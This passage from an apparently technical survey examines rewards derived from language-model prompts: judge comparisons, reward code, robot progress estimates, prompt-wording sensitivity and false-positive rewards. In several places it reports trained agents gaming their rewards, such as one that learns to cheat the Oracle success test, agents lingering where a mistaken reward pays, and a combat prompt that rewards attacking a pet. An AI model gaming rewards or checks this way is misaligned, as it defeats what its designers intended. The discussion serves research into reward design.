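| Yuheng, larger version | Several, with percentages | 9.8 | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Several, with percentages | 12.0 | 80.9% |
| GRM 2.0, larger version | First and last | 21.9 | 73.1% |
| RoboReward, larger version | None | 18.5 | 57.3% |
| Robometer | None | 22.9 | 54.6% |

The models without reference pictures had to guess the scale, so part of their error comes from using a different one. Yuheng had a further advantage because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, although people checked the test labels. Still, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is fairly even, and suggests a general-purpose model can now judge robots about as well as the best specialised one when given reference pictures. Even these two models put about one attempt in five in the wrong third.

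The labels seem to matter more than the amount of data. Yuheng learned from 16,321 recordings, about 1/65 as many as Robometer, in which other AI models had marked stalls, slips and drops. Training the same network on elapsed time instead of these labels raised its average error from 9.8 to 24.6 points.

Yuheng judges each image without using earlier ones, which can cause errors when two stages of a task look alike. If an image could come from either 20 or 80 per cent of the way through, a model that averages the possibilities will estimate 50 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images and chooses the likely value closest to its previous estimate. On a parcel-handling task, it tracked progress more accurately than an earlier method that also used labelled stages.

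Yuheng's developers propose turning these estimates into a reward by rewarding the robot for changes in progress, γp̂ₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁, and adding a bonus for finishing. This is potential-based shaping with the estimate as the potential, so a robot that waits beside the drawer gains nothing and one that drops the fork loses reward immediately. The method requires a camera with a clear view and one successful demonstration, which doesn't have to come from a robot. Given only four pictures of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate as a reference, Yuheng rated a robot gripper's successful attempt at 97.6 per cent and a five-fingered robot hand's failed attempt at 1.1 per cent.

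## Which kind of prompt-derived reward works best

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of reward on tasks that suited it. Motif learned from a game full of messages, Eureka ran in simulators that expose their state, and CLIP scored poses that a single picture can show. Klissarov and colleagues compared all four kinds on the same tasks in 2024.

### Four methods on the same tasks

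The tasks came from four areas, which Klissarov and colleagues chose to be as different as possible in length, input and available actions:

- five short tasks on web pages, such as ticking checkboxes, counting shapes and playing noughts and crosses, on which earlier systems had done badly;
- Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word from coloured hints about its letters;
- NetHack, measured by the game's score;
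- Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, knock a ball into a goal and sweep an object into a hole.

The researchers gave the agents no reward from the environment and used its scores and success rates only to measure the results. Llama 3 judged the text observations in three areas, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged the camera images of the arm. Each result is an average over ten training runs, and the researchers did not tune the learning algorithms.

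Only comparisons produced useful rewards in all four areas. Direct scores, where the judge rated single observations from 0 to 5, did nearly as well on the web tasks, which have short episodes that don't vary much, but fell far behind on NetHack. Code did well or badly depending on the input available to it. Similarity between the observation and the written goal did worst overall.

The NetHack prompts for scores and for comparisons were almost identical, including the sentence about maximizing the score. Both gave the judge equally clear guidance on what to look for, so the difference in results must come from the form of the answer or its later use. A likely reason is that ratings need a stable scale. A judge that reads only "The door opens." has to choose between a 2 and a 3, and make the same choice next time. Choosing between two messages requires no scale, and a reward model trained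 on many such choices averages out some of the mistakes.

On the robot arm, "comparison" is a loose description, because the printed prompt contains a separate question about whether each image satisfies the task, not a question about which image is better. The advantage over ratings there may therefore come more from the reward model than from comparing images.

The similarity reward was also at a disadvantage because, for text, it used a sentence encoder far smaller than Llama 3. A larger encoder might have done better, since Rocamonde and colleagues had found that only the largest of four CLIP models provided a reward that worked for training a robot to kneel.

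The ranking comes from one study, which used judges from 2024. Replacing Llama 3 with Qwen 2.5 changed little, but a newer vision-language model did much better than PaliGemma on the arm. Ratings have also improved since then, so the gap between ratings and comparisons may well be smaller now. SeekJudge's graded scores were good enough to train computer-use agents, and GPT-6 Astra could estimate a robot's progress fairly accurately when given reference pictures.

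Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents on rewards that people had designed for these environments. Agents trained on comparisons averaged 89.93, and those trained on human-designed rewards averaged 86.3, on a scale that combines success rates with a normalised NetHack score. The 89.93 includes a robotics result obtained after the judge had extra training on captioned images. Without that training, the arm swept the object into the hole in only 15 per cent of attempts. The researchers don't claim to have beaten human designers, because an expert could always write the same knowledge into a reward by hand. The results do suggest that prompting can produce rewards about as good as a competent designer's in three of the four areas.

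### What code needed

For the robotic tasks, Klissarov and colleagues measured how much help a language model needed to write a good reward program.

| Source of the reward | Success without help | Success with help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | 0% | 79% | An expert demonstration in the prompt |
| Code by GPT-4o, from the robot's own state data | 5% | 76% | Background knowledge about the environment |
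| Code by Llama 3 70B, from the robot's own state data | 0% | 10% | Background knowledge about the environment |
| Comparisons by PaliGemma, from images | 72% | – | – |

GPT-4o's programs were useless without help, but with it they did about as well as comparisons, given margins of error of 6 to 8 points. The researchers' main argument for comparisons is that theirs came from PaliGemma, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, which had neither a demonstration nor state data. But PaliGemma's 72 per cent success rate may include the effect of extra training on captions. If that figure is an average over the three tasks, and one of them had a success rate of 15 per cent, the other two would have needed rates of about 100 per cent.

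Code probably did not get a fair test. In their printed prompts for the web tasks, Wordle and NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues asked for code that "will help make progress towards the goal" and never mentioned a reward. A language model could reasonably answer with a program that plays the game. The ban on environment rewards also ruled out a search like Eureka's, which depends on the task's own score. The language model updated its program as the agent gathered experience, but this was less than a full search.

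People who train robots in simulation can reply that the help requires no extra work. Their simulator already computes the position of every object, its source code names the variables, and they usually have a test for success. Under those conditions, Eureka did at least as well as human designers on most tasks, including some much harder than opening a drawer. A person can also read a reward program and find the line that is wrong, which nobody can do with a reward model. Klissarov and colleagues accept that their objections may not apply in a controlled simulation.

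The choice depends mostly on what the designer has to work with. If there are readable state variables and a measure of success, it makes sense to try reward code first. Comparisons work better for an agent that receives only text or images, though a direct verdict from the language model may be enough if the episodes are short.

### Why a judge's reward can speed up learning

Klissarov and colleagues offer an explanation for why comparisons work, with *Door Key* as their simplest example. The judge compared observations drawn at random from throughout whole episodes, and the resulting reward model identified the moments when the agent took the key and opened the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with a sparse reward of 1 at the goal.

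In the earlier episode, the agent picks up the key at step 4, opens the door at step 9 and reaches the goal at step 14. The simplest learning algorithms estimate the value of each state from the value of the state after it. If only the goal is rewarded, the first success gives value only to the last step before the goal. Each further success passes some of that value one step back, so the agent has to succeed about 14 times before its first move benefits. With rewards for the key and the door as well, the next reward is never more than five steps away. The agent can also start learning from the key before it ever reaches the goal. Practical algorithms pass information back faster, but the signal gets noisier the further it travels.

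For a more general test, the researchers compared the judge's learned reward with the value functions of agents of different skill in Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World. The better the agent, the more closely its value function correlated with the judge's reward, and this correlation was stronger than the one between the judge's reward and the environment's reward. In Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player as a program, estimated its value function by simulation, and found that it correlated almost perfectly with the judge's reward.

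If an agent's heuristic were the value function of the best policy, the agent would only have to look one step ahead to act optimally. The judge's reward only roughly approximates that function, so the agent still has to look further ahead, but less far than it would without the reward.

However, a strong correlation doesn't make a reward safe to add up over an episode. A value function ranks states in roughly the way that misled most participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, so a reward of this kind still needs something like Motif's message count or the potential-based form, which rewards only changes in potential.

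The correlation also depends on the judge having information about the rules. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the judge's reward correlated very poorly with good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation.

### Letting the language model act

A language model that can judge states can also be asked to choose the actions itself. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4o did this with as much help as the researchers could give it, including solutions by expert players and several rounds of criticising its own plans. On the web tasks, where an action is something like clicking a named button, it matched the agents trained on comparisons. It did badly in the other three areas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental Gemini model did no better. Adding the learned reward to the prompt made no significant difference.

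Part of the problem was that the models often could not predict what an action would do. When asked to write out the next observation, a language model was right 65 per cent of the time on the web tasks, 28 per cent in Wordle and never in NetHack.

After a million steps, a language model that had learned to imitate a large set of expert examples succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a small policy trained on comparisons. The small policy needed no expert examples and about 350 times less computation, even including the judge's computation. A language model that learned to act by reinforcement learning alone succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

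By 2026 the case for having the language model produce the policy itself was much stronger. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) describes PromptPO, which has a language model write the whole policy as a program instead of choosing actions one by one. Gemini 3 Pro receives the state variables, the possible actions and the reward function as Python code, but is not told how the environment responds to actions. It writes ten candidate policies, a script runs them, and the model comments on the best one before writing ten more.

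PromptPO matched or beat the best of several standard learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 of them it needed less than a tenth as many steps. It did well on four Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer. It lost on four of six tasks in which the policy had to set the force at each joint, such as making a simulated animal run.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the standard algorithms start with no knowledge of the environments, while Gemini's training data covers many of them. Gemini reproduced one maze from the public documentation, so the researchers had to design a new one. But they also randomly generated five grid worlds with squares whose effects the model had to discover. PromptPO matched the standard algorithms on these, often by writing a planning algorithm into its policy, though every method failed on two of the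 five.

PromptPO replaces the training, but a person or a language model still has to write the reward function that goes into the prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that the method would struggle if the reward were a neural network, since it would have no readable formula to reason about. That would exclude reward models learned from comparisons, and it gives rewards written as code an advantage they didn't have in 2024.

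Language models have also started to control robots without a reward function. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, with perfect results on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes were placed in the rack.

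Results on real hardware are lower but rising quickly. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent across 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in the company's index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. In a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one dedicated policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

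### When a reward is still worth deriving

Deriving a reward can be unnecessary for simple control problems. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models balance a pendulum, drive a hopping robot and keep a pinball in the air. Nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy by reinforcement learning than when they wrote a controller directly. To train a policy, a model also had to choose a reward, set up the environment and manage long runs, and any of these could go wrong. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the pinball game. It did poorly with the other ways of controlling the flippers but was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

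Speed is a better reason to train a policy. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They had to pause the simulator while waiting for each command. A program written in advance avoids the delay, but PromptPO failed on exactly the tasks where the program has to set joint forces. A small trained network is fast enough and can learn movements that no person or machine has managed to write down.

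Cost also matters if the agent will repeat the task often. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a hard object-selection test, against 30 per cent for conventional control software, at about $5 per episode. A thousand repetitions would cost about $5,000, whereas a trained policy costs almost nothing to run. But training takes time, such as the hours of supervised practice that SPEAR's real arm needed. If a robot will do a job only once, it makes more sense to have the language model control it directly than to train a policy.

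## Changing behaviour by changing the prompt

To change an agent's behaviour with a hand-written reward, a designer has to work out new terms and weights. With a prompt-derived reward, editing a sentence and retraining may be enough. This is an advantage only if the agent's behaviour follows the meaning of the prompt, changing when the request changes but staying similar when only the wording does. In the experiments so far, changes in meaning usually changed the agent's behaviour, but so did some changes that nobody expected to matter.

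### Three agents from one template

Klissarov and colleagues wrote Motif's prompt as a template with fixed instructions for comparing two messages and a space for an optional modifier, a sentence or two about the kind of agent to prefer. In most experiments the modifier was the sentence about maximizing the score. Without a modifier, the prompt was neutral, and the judgments depended on what the language model already associated with good play.

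The researchers then wrote three new modifiers. Each named one thing to prefer and some other things never to prefer.

| Agent | What the judge should prefer | What the judge should never prefer | Change from the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Agents that maximize their gold | Agents that fight, raise the score in other ways or go down the dungeon | 106% more gold (64 to 157) |
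| Descender | Agents that go down the dungeon | Agents that fight, raise the score in other ways or collect any gold | 17% more descents (9 to 26) |
| Monster Slayer | Agents that engage in combat | Agents that collect any gold or go down the dungeon | 150% more kills (140 to 161) |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets. The judge labelled the same 500,000 pairs of messages each time, so the differences between the agents come from the modifiers. A new modifier takes a minute to write, but using it requires the judge to relabel all the pairs and a new agent to train from scratch.

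The Descender changed least, probably in part because the judge was given only the game's messages. Picking up gold and hitting a monster produce clear messages, but messages about staircases are ambiguous, as MaestroMotif's developers later found. The messages that gained most from the Descender's modifier were an odd mix of some about doors, one about recovering from blindness, one announcing a full moon, and two about swapping places with the pet. The researchers think the judge treated swapping places as a sign of swift movement.

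These results don't show whether the prohibitions worked, because the researchers reported only one measure for each agent. The Gold Collector found more gold, but it may have fought as much as before. Since Motif replaces low scores with 0, a low score can remove a reward but can't impose a penalty. The Gold Collector therefore isn't penalized for killing a newt, and killing one that stands in front of some gold still helps it reach the gold.

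A modifier can also give the judge hints about a goal that would probably have guided its judgements anyway. The usual modifier, which improved the agents' game scores, stated an aim and named three ways to achieve it. The experiment added both at once, so it can't show whether the aim or the hints helped more.

### How the combat prompt affected the pet

To see how the modifiers changed the reward, Klissarov and colleagues ranked a set of messages by their scores under each prompt and listed those that rose furthest compared with the neutral prompt. For the Gold Collector, these included messages about finding a few gold pieces, hearing someone count money, and trying to open a door. Trying to open a door makes sense as an anticipatory reward, since there may be gold behind it.

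The Monster Slayer's list included "You hit the newt.", "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!", so the reward favoured being in a fight even if the fight was going badly. The list also included "Really attack the little dog?", which the game shows when the player is about to attack the pet.

With the usual prompt, messages about kicking the pet had some of the lowest scores, although that prompt also recommended killing monsters. The combat modifier, by contrast, made fighting itself the goal and didn't specify whom to fight, so the judge applied it to any target, including the pet. A designer could easily add a clause about pets, but would have to think of it first. Forgetting it is much like leaving a term out of a hand-written reward function.

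The researchers found this side effect in the reward but didn't measure whether the Monster Slayer attacked its pet more often. It may not have, because their list shows which messages rose most in the ranking, and a message that rose from the bottom to just below the median would still earn no reward.

### Opposite goals in almost the same words

Zheng and colleagues reused the gold and combat modifiers in ONI, and measured gold and kills for both agents. The agents received no reward from the environment. When the reward came from the judge's stored labels, the agent with the gold goal collected more gold and the agent with the combat goal killed more monsters.

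The researchers also gave the two goals to their reward based on text similarity, which had done well on several NetHack tasks. This time it produced two agents that behaved almost identically. The method turns each word into a vector and adds the vectors up:

v(text) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

The reward is the similarity between the sum for the game's message and the sum for the goal. This is called a bag-of-words method because word order doesn't change the sum. Zheng and colleagues summarize their two goals as "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". These contain the same seven words, so their sums are identical and every message would earn the same reward under either goal. The full modifiers were longer and not perfect rearrangements of each other, but they shared most of their important words. "Never" adds one more vector to the sum, but it can't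 reverse the meaning of the words after it.

The comparison somewhat favoured the judge. ONI's prompt includes four labelled example messages, and the researchers changed the labels to suit the goal. Picking up five gold pieces was labelled helpful for the gold goal and unhelpful for the combat goal, while killing a goblin was labelled the other way round. The similarity method had only the modifier. Some of ONI's success may therefore come from the examples, although Motif's modifiers worked without any.

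### Two wordings of one request

Klissarov and colleagues also rewrote Motif's template while trying to keep its meaning. Both versions instructed the judge to start with its knowledge of NetHack and compare the two items from first principles. The table shows the main differences.

| Part of the prompt | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the two items | Descriptions | Messages |
| Position of the modifier | Before the instructions for analysis | After them |
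| Analysis | Describe the semantics of each item | Summarize each item's meaning and obvious effect |
| Uncertainty | No instruction | Comment on it |
| Basis for the choice | "most likely to make some progress towards the goal" | "most likely to show improvement with respect to the goal" |
| Answering "none" | Allowed | Allowed under high uncertainty |

On the score task, the two prompts led to no significant difference in performance, whether or not the agent also received the game's own reward. On the Oracle task, the agent learned to cheat the success test with the original prompt and hardly ever left the first level, while with the reworded prompt it learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. Nothing in the new wording discouraged cheating, so the better result was luck.

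The prompts are not perfectly equivalent, since only the reworded one mentions uncertainty. This difference may have changed how often the judge answered "none", and therefore the reward, even if the judge's other choices stayed the same.

A change of wording can affect behaviour through several steps:

1. The judge makes a different choice for some pairs, most likely those where neither message is clearly better.
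2. The reward model learns from these choices, so some messages gain or lose reward, and a few cross the median.
3. The agent spends more time on whatever now earns more, and gets into different situations as a result.
4. If one of these situations leads to the task's own reward, training reinforces the behaviour that led there.

The last step can turn a small difference into a large one. On the Oracle task, the reward for success is so much larger than the judge's reward that the agent is likely to keep whichever route to success it finds first.

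Suppose an agent would discover the cheat about once in 10,000 episodes and reach the Oracle honestly about once in 20,000. In two-thirds of cases, it would find the cheat first. If a new wording made the cheat four times rarer, those odds would reverse. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in the odds can be enough to change the final strategy.

The score task is different because the agent earns points from the start and can earn them in many ways. If a new wording makes it fight slightly more and explore slightly less, its total changes only a little. Klissarov and colleagues likewise suggest that wording matters less when a wider range of behaviour counts as success. They call for more research on how changes to the prompt affect behaviour. A single pair of prompts is too little evidence to show how common such reversals are.

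Both prompts asked for a high score and neither mentioned the Oracle, so the judge had no basis for preferring one route to the Oracle over another. The researchers suggest a modifier that directs the agent to the right branch of the dungeon. A prompt's exact wording would probably matter less if the prompt covered the most important part of the task.

### Synonyms, examples and explanations

Kwon and colleagues found their judge less sensitive to wording. They changed the prompt for the stubborn negotiating style one part at a time and measured how many of GPT-3's labels were correct.

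| Version of the prompt | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97% |
| "Headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" instead of "stubborn" | 91% |
| Different example negotiations | 93% |
| Different explanations of the examples | 79% |

Even the worst of these averages looks respectable beside the 58 per cent reached by the small network the researchers used as a baseline. But the share of wrong labels tripled with the synonyms, from 3 to 9 per cent, and was seven times the original share with the new explanations. The researchers also tried leaving the explanations out, but this removes information instead of rewording it, which may account for part of the drop.

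They did not train agents on these labels, and their other experiments showed that labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to the resulting agent's behaviour. They did train agents after removing the rules of the Ultimatum Game from the prompt. Removing the rules raised labelling accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the agents' accuracy by about 9 when the prompt included one explained example, but lowered them by about 4 and 5 points when it included ten unexplained examples. They concluded that the rules made no consistent difference.

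GPT-3 may have handled synonyms well because the prompt contained three worked examples. A model that doesn't recognize "froward" can still infer from the examples that Alice is supposed to repeat her proposal. Stubbornness was also easy to check because it had a definite pattern. Motif's prompt contained no examples, and its model had to judge what counts as progress in a game where almost anything might count.

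### Measuring sensitivity to wording

More recent studies have measured the effect of wording on a larger scale, mostly with judges that evaluate text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took prompts from existing evaluations and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. Human reviewers checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The researchers ran five language models on all five versions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

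When a judge received the same prompt five times, with almost no randomness in its replies, kappa was 0.89, but across the five wordings it averaged 0.40. Ten people who rated answers using the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so the paraphrases alone can't explain the judges' disagreement. The judges were most consistent when they had something definite to check. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, but 0.28 for rating open-ended answers from 1 to 10. No wording was consistently best, and prompts that were closer in meaning did not produce more similar verdicts.

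None of the five models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer judges may be more stable. But a larger judge isn't necessarily more stable. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges from six providers and found that parameter count did not predict stability within a model family.

They also separated the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. Each judge evaluated an item twice with one prompt and twice with a paraphrase. The effect of rewording is the rate of agreement when the prompt stays the same minus the rate of agreement between the two prompts. If a judge repeats its own verdict 97 per cent of the time but gives the same verdict across wordings only 90 per cent of the time, the effect is 7 percentage points. The researchers point out that a very inconsistent judge can seem insensitive to wording, because its rate of agreement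 is already too low to fall much further. They therefore ignored results for judges that repeated their own verdicts less than 90 per cent of the time.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most for ratings from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next worst task, and ratings remained the least stable when the researchers reduced the scale to two values. Choices between two items were more stable. In the 2024 comparison of methods, ratings from 0 to 5 also produced much worse NetHack agents than pairwise comparisons did. However, ONI's yes-or-no labels for single messages worked about as well as its comparisons.

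A paraphrase can also change a prompt's meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because one of the prompts reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

### Why wording is worse than noise

Random sampling also makes judges inconsistent. When Subasic and colleagues increased the randomness of the models' output to a commonly used setting, kappa for an unchanged prompt fell to 0.39, about the same as for the paraphrases. Wording might therefore seem to matter no more than ordinary randomness.

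For a learned reward, however, the two have different effects. Suppose the judge is undecided between "You hit the newt." and "The door opens.", and chooses at random each time. Over many comparisons its choices balance out, and the reward model gives the two messages similar scores. Now suppose a phrase in the prompt makes the judge slightly more likely to favour fighting. The phrase is in every comparison, so the choices no longer balance out. More comparisons only make the reward model learn the bias more precisely.

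Some evidence suggests that wording shifts verdicts in this systematic way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two judges answered ten questions, 20 times each, with two equivalent prompts. The answer most often preferred changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those 5 may have been nearly even, in which case the majority could have changed by chance.

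All of these studies checked only labels. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, also trained policies. They prompted language models to imagine users of apps for quitting smoking or improving mental well-being, and to predict how much effort a user would make after, say, a persuasive message. A learning algorithm used these predictions as rewards, rather than judgements of behaviour against a goal. The researchers then tested the resulting policies on simulated users based on real data.

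In one study, researchers wrote ten paraphrases of every prompt and found relatively large differences between them. The differences were often too large to tell which language model was better. Small changes in wording also sometimes drastically affected whether a model kept to the required answer format. This matters for judges too, because Motif and the method of Kwon and colleagues both discard replies that a program can't read.

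### Averaging over several wordings

The obvious remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and average the answers:

r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

where r₁ to r_K are the rewards from K different wordings. If the errors due to wording are independent and similar in size, averaging divides their typical size by √K, so four wordings halve it. Averaging doesn't help with errors that all the wordings share. If every version of a combat prompt leads the judge to approve of attacking the pet, so will the average.

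In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) score the steps of a mathematical solution by averaging over four prompts. A step scores higher if it raises a language model's probability for the correct answer and lowers it for wrong answers. The researchers tested a reward model trained on these scores by having it find mistakes and choose the best of several finished solutions, but did not use it for reinforcement learning.

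Averaging over five wordings also requires five times as many queries. Subasic and colleagues developed a selective version that relies on the verdicts that stay the same across wordings. It kept 86 per cent of the gain in robustness with about twice as many queries as a single prompt. They tested it on labels, without training an agent.

A system like Motif could probably average over several prompt wordings without extra queries to the language model. The model judges each of the 500,000 pairs once, and a program could pick one of five wordings at random for each pair. The reward model is trained on all the answers together, so it would learn something close to the average preference. The effect of wording would then be more like random noise, which a large number of comparisons can reduce.

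Developers can also try to make the judge less sensitive to how a principle is worded. They could train it on the same pairs of items under different principles, so that its verdicts depend on the principle, and on paraphrases of each principle, so that rewording alone doesn't change them.

A program could also search for a better prompt, much as Eureka searches for better reward code, but it is difficult to decide which prompt is better. Checking each candidate against correct labels takes little compute, yet a prompt that produces more accurate labels may still produce a worse agent. Training an agent with each candidate is a more reliable test, but for Motif it would take 2 billion steps per prompt.

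## Wrong judgements and what they do to learning

Rewording a prompt can shift a judge's verdicts, but judges also make mistakes unrelated to wording. How much a mistake matters depends partly on whether it repeats. Random errors, which the judge might well not make if asked again, mostly average out. But if the judge makes the same mistake about the same kind of behaviour every time, the error is systematic, and an agent can learn to seek out whatever the error rewards.

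A false positive is a reward for behaviour that doesn't meet the goal, such as bumping into the locked door in *Door Key*. A false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does meet the goal, such as picking up the key.

### How a small reward can outweigh the goal

Suppose that a goal worth 1 is twenty steps away and that the discount factor is 0.95. Heading for the goal is then worth 0.95²⁰ now, or about 0.36. Suppose also that the judge mistakenly gives 0.1 for every step the agent spends beside a certain wall. If the episode can go on indefinitely, staying there is worth

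0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2

After four steps beside the wall, the agent has collected more than the goal is worth. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent never has a reason to leave. If the mistaken reward came only once, it would be worth 0.1, and the agent would do better to head for the goal. Dividing the reward by the cube of the message count, as Motif does, would have nearly the same effect, cutting the total from 2 to about 0.12.

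Now suppose the judge makes the opposite mistake and overlooks the goal half the time. The goal is then worth 0.18 on average. The agent learns more slowly, but reaching the goal is still the best it can do, since nothing else earns a reward.

Even random false positives can do harm when the judge is queried at every step. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives 1 on one step in ten, wherever the agent is, and the episode ends at the goal. An agent that heads for the goal collects about 1.28 from mistaken rewards on the way and 0.36 for arriving, or 1.64 in total. An agent that avoids the goal forever collects 2. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward would solve this problem, because the errors are equally likely everywhere. Correcting for the wall is much harder without first finding out that the wall is the problem.

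### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these errors in agents that follow written instructions. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a survival game called Crafter that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, and a grid task where the agent must visit several objects in the right order. Each game came with a list of instructions. The list for Montezuma's Revenge had 97, including one to climb down the middle ladder.

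The reward was the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the current instruction, as measured by a version of CLIP fine-tuned on expert play. Once this reward added up to 2 for one instruction, the system moved on to the next. The agent also received the game's own sparse reward. One version of the similarity reward used only the latest frame, and another used changes over several frames.

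With instruction rewards from either version, agents did much worse in Crafter and the grid task than with the game's reward alone, and no better in Montezuma's Revenge. A map of the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned them across large areas far from the targets, and even for falling off a cliff. In the grid task the reward model also missed many real successes, perhaps because CLIP had learned from pictures that look nothing like coloured shapes on a grid.

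To find what the similarity scores failed to measure, the researchers mismatched recordings and instructions by playing recordings backwards, cutting them short, joining two in the wrong order, or putting "do not" in front of the instruction. The scores stayed high, although the reward models had trained on similar mismatches as examples of failure. If the instruction was to fetch a tool and repair a machine, an agent could therefore earn much of the reward by only fetching the tool.

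Ordinary tests had not revealed the problem. In Crafter, about 98 per cent of the clips that the reward model approved in its test data matched the instruction. But the test data came from expert players, and a learning agent does many things that experts never do. The false positives don't account for the whole result in Crafter, because the fixed list of instructions was also a handicap. For instance, it included no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks.

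### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

For a cleaner test, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with programs that read the agent's exact position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to pass through three rooms and leave by a particular door. All the agents in the table also received a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

| Reward for following instructions | Success rate | Total reward over the course of training |
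|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Given for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When order didn't matter, the agents kept trying to walk to the door, the last instruction, without first getting the key. They could have earned more by completing every instruction, but they seldom discovered this in the time available.

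The researchers treat the agent without instruction rewards as an extreme case of false negatives, because it gets nothing for any correct step. It still succeeded every time, so they conclude that false positives are worse. But this conclusion depends on the novelty bonus, which gave the agent another way to find the goal. Without the bonus, agents that received no instruction rewards never succeeded, while agents with correct ones always did.

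In another test, they either removed some percentage of the correct rewards or added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. The added rewards hurt learning more, but a game has far more locations than targets, so the same percentage produced many more added rewards than removed ones.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect false positives to do more harm than false negatives. If the reward is a rough estimate of how good each state is, the gap between the agent's policy and the best one depends on underestimates along the best route and overestimates wherever the agent actually goes. Training can make the overestimates a bigger problem, because the agent goes where the estimates are high. This argument only sets an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't prove that every false positive is worse than every false negative.

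### A more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It replaces the similarity score with a single reward for each instruction:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q so that about 90 per cent of known correct examples would pass. The other term, p, is the share of steps on which the previous version of the policy appeared to satisfy the instruction. If the agent seems to be climbing a ladder 40 per cent of the time, the reward for climbing it is 0.6.

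The table shows the scores for the reward model that used single frames. The score combines success rates on the separate parts of each game, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid task | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
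| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in the grid task, but a novelty bonus alone scored higher. The instructions clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, and only when combined with the novelty bonus. In Crafter, subtracting p hurt performance because the player has to drink repeatedly to survive, and repetition counts as a sign of a faulty reward in BiMI. Without this term, the score was 10.7.

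The agents trained for one million steps, or eight million in Montezuma's Revenge, which takes about a billion steps to master. The results therefore show which rewards help early in training, when the goal is hardest to find. The researchers acknowledge that tasks with sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partial success can help an agent explore.

### How much noise is too much?

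Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an exact limit for one common way of training language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The important quantity is

J = t − b

where, as before, t is the share of good answers that the checker rewards and b is the share of bad ones. If p is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

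dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

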